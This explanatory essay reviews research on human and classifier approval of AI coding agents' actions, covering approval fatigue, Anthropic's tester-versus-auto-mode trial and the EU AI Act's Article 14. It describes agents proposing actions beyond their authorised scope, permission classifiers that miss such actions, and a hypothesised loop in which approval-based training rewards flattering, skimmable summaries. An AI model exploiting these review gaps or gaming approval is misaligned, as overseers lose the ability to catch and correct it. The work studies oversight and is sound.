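*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions ran without anyone looking at them, and some users had accepted that risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human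 Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

Time pressure makes this worse, because people use agents to work faster. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 77% looked harder at the riskier requests, those to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

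Developers who carefully review the code their AI agents write may not review the agents' actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Reading the finished code cannot make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that deletes a database or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

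Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of other developers). The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may also see more go wrong, so the gap does not show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. Both surveys relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and people probably overstate how carefully they review actions.

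### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

To measure what people approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

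The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then compared them with auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only one or by neither.

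| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The table also shows that a tester would have added little as a backup to the classifier. If the two had made their mistakes independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused only six, perhaps because some of the commands the classifier missed also looked harmless to people. Using both would have cut the number of missed commands from 116 to 110.

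Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random, so testers who saw many prompts may have differed from the rest. If fatigue caused the drop, asking less often could protect users better. A reviewer who sees only a short list of risky actions and catches 17% of the dangerous ones stops more of them than a reviewer who sees every action and catches 5%, as long as the list includes more than about 29% of all dangerous actions.

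Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. It made auto mode the default on several plans from August 14, 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this to every plan. The company also had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since business customers who used auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. The counts are clear enough, but the comparison doesn't test whether auto mode lets safe commands through. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no figure from the trial for safe commands that auto mode blocked.

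The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Developers might be more careful with a real database, or less careful after months of approval prompts. Anthropic therefore also examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve each step.

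Manual approval that stops only 13.6% of dangerous commands is still better than no check, provided that people don't rely on it too much. By the formula for risk compensation, a user who trusted the prompts would cancel their benefit by letting the agent attempt dangerous commands about 16% more often. Nobody has measured whether users do this.

### What an automated check cannot know

In Anthropic's trial, the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. On the commands tested, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions as one with a human reviewer to do as much harm. These commands were clearly dangerous, but many harmful actions are ordinary ones applied to the wrong thing, such as deleting a colleague's files along with the user's own.

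In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested automated checks on actions of this second kind. They gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code the same 128 jobs, such as cancelling tasks or clearing out old files. Each job had fixed limits on what the agent was allowed to change, but the user's request often didn't state them.

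| | Actions outside the limits that the check approved | Permitted actions that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

In these small samples, the checks were not detectably more likely to block forbidden actions than permitted ones. Using a more capable model as the checker did not solve the problem. In a repeat of the test with Claude Code, the number of forbidden actions approved fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict and Claude Code blocks actions that receive none. It also blocked many more permitted actions.

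The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stating the limits clearly helped more than using a better checker. When the researchers added a sentence that did so, the checks approved between 8% and 26% of those 132 actions, down from between 67% and 92%, and blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the jobs with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

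A person asked to approve the same deletion may know whose files they are. A company loses that knowledge when it replaces the user with a classifier, though Yang and colleagues did not test whether users would have acted on it or clicked "approve" anyway.

Replacing many reviewers with one classifier also creates a common cause of failure. Two tired developers will often miss different things, but a command that gets past the classifier for one customer may get past it for all of them. The classifier may also miss the same problems as the agent, as related models often do. In Qwen Code, the same model served as both agent and classifier.

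### The case for keeping a person

People do much better when the prompts are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language.

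People who were asked to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones. For a second group, a model handled the safest actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so seeing fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The study took about 11 minutes, which was probably too short for people to get tired.

These figures are far higher than Anthropic's 13.6%, but the two studies measured different things. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested, so participants had reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Not all of Yan's seven actions were harmful, either. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad of the help.

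A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Setting the rules may have made them less wary, but the study could not establish that. Yan also recruited part of this group later, without random assignment.

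Approval also records who authorised an action. A company can ask a developer why they accepted a command, and a developer who expects that question has a reason to read the command before accepting it. But this helps only if the prompt gives the developer enough information to judge the command. If it doesn't, the company can blame the developer for a mistake, but approval hasn't made the mistake less likely.

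Human approval is most useful for rare actions that nobody can undo. A bank transfer or a change to a live database is worth a minute's thought, and people are less likely to approve such requests by habit if they see only two a week. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when its instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions personally for high-stakes changes to production systems.

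### How agents may weaken their supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of today's agents makes good supervision harder the longer people do it. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue their own goal while following the agent's plan, judging each step and foreseeing what might go wrong. The agent produces text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim. They also lose practice, as Bainbridge warned.

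Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the agents' actions. A tired user tends to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour more such summaries, which make the next user less likely to look closely. Each step is plausible, and research on flattery by chatbots supports part of the loop, but they cite no measurement of the whole loop in a working agent.

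Their proposals fall into six groups:

- **Deliberate friction**, such as having users record their own view before they see the agent's, or asking them what an approval assumes.
- **Fewer and better decisions**, by limiting what an agent may do alone, grouping related actions into one review and letting software check whatever needs no judgement.
- **Monitoring of the reviewers**, for instance by planting known errors or noticing when reviews get shorter as the work gets harder.
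- **Training**, including regular practice at the task without AI.
- **Limits on workload**, such as enforced breaks and shifts.
- **Better incentives**, so that reviewers do not benefit from approving the work or have targets that punish them for taking time.

The evidence for these measures is uneven. Planted errors have a good precedent in airport screening, and having people decide first has reduced over-reliance in other settings. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands, which fits the idea of giving reviewers something concrete to look at. Limits on what an agent may do worked very well when Yang and colleagues wrote them for a specific job, but poorly when Yan's participants set them for broad categories. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form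 of workplace surveillance and that people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder.

They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it is still working. There are some signs of adaptation, though. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole, although the records do not show whether they catch more mistakes that way.

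Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but argue that users rarely study explanations closely and that the explanations can be wrong. They add that no interface can fully prevent approval fatigue in long sessions, or make up for a user who lacks the skills to judge the work. Still others think well-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that training based on users' approval can't be trusted to produce such AI if the users aren't paying attention.

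### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing or the safety parts of certain products. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

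- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must each verify the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can run a dangerous command, so most approval prompts in such tools probably fall outside the article.

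None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amendment published in July 2026 moved the dates to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendment also softened a separate duty on companies to train their staff. Companies must now support staff in developing an understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

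Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and the Act requires only that people be able to stay aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since teaching people about the bias reduced only commission errors in Skitka's experiment.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong company, or at least that it should not fall on the developer alone. The developer has to make awareness possible, but the bias also depends on workload, motivation and organisation, which the employer using the system controls. The employer's own duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. Enforcement will also be difficult, because proving that an official relied too much on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier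 suggest that the technical standards now being written to accompany the Act should refer to current research on the bias.

### When a human check excuses an unsafe system

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. People cannot reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, he argued, so rules that depend on people to do so give a false sense of security. Agencies can then adopt flawed systems on the grounds that a person makes the final decision, and avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

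Suppose an agency refuses to use any system that wrongly denies benefits to more than 1% of applicants, and a new system wrongly denies them to 2%. Officials adopt the system because they assume that caseworkers will correct nine out of ten of these errors, reducing the rate to 0.2%. If the caseworkers correct only 14%, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the true rate is 1.7%. The caseworkers still reduce the harm, but the agency would not have adopted the system if officials had known how few errors they would catch. Whether applicants end up worse off depends on how many mistakes the agency made before.

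Defenders of the Act can reply that it treats oversight as an addition to a sound system, not a substitute for one. High-risk systems must also meet requirements such as risk management and technical documentation, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist despite those requirements. It also requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so a caseworker who merely signs off its decisions should not be enough. This reply is convincing as a reading of the law, but it depends on regulators being able to distinguish effective oversight from merely signing off decisions, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be hard.

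Removing the human check would leave a flawed system in place without the person who can stop it. A better response to Green's criticism would be to measure how well the check works before relying on it. The agency could plant known errors among real cases, measure what percentage the caseworkers correct under their normal workload, and use that figure instead of 90% when deciding whether the system is safe enough. A company could test its approval prompts, or the classifier that replaces them, in the same way, as long as it also counted the safe actions each one blocked.
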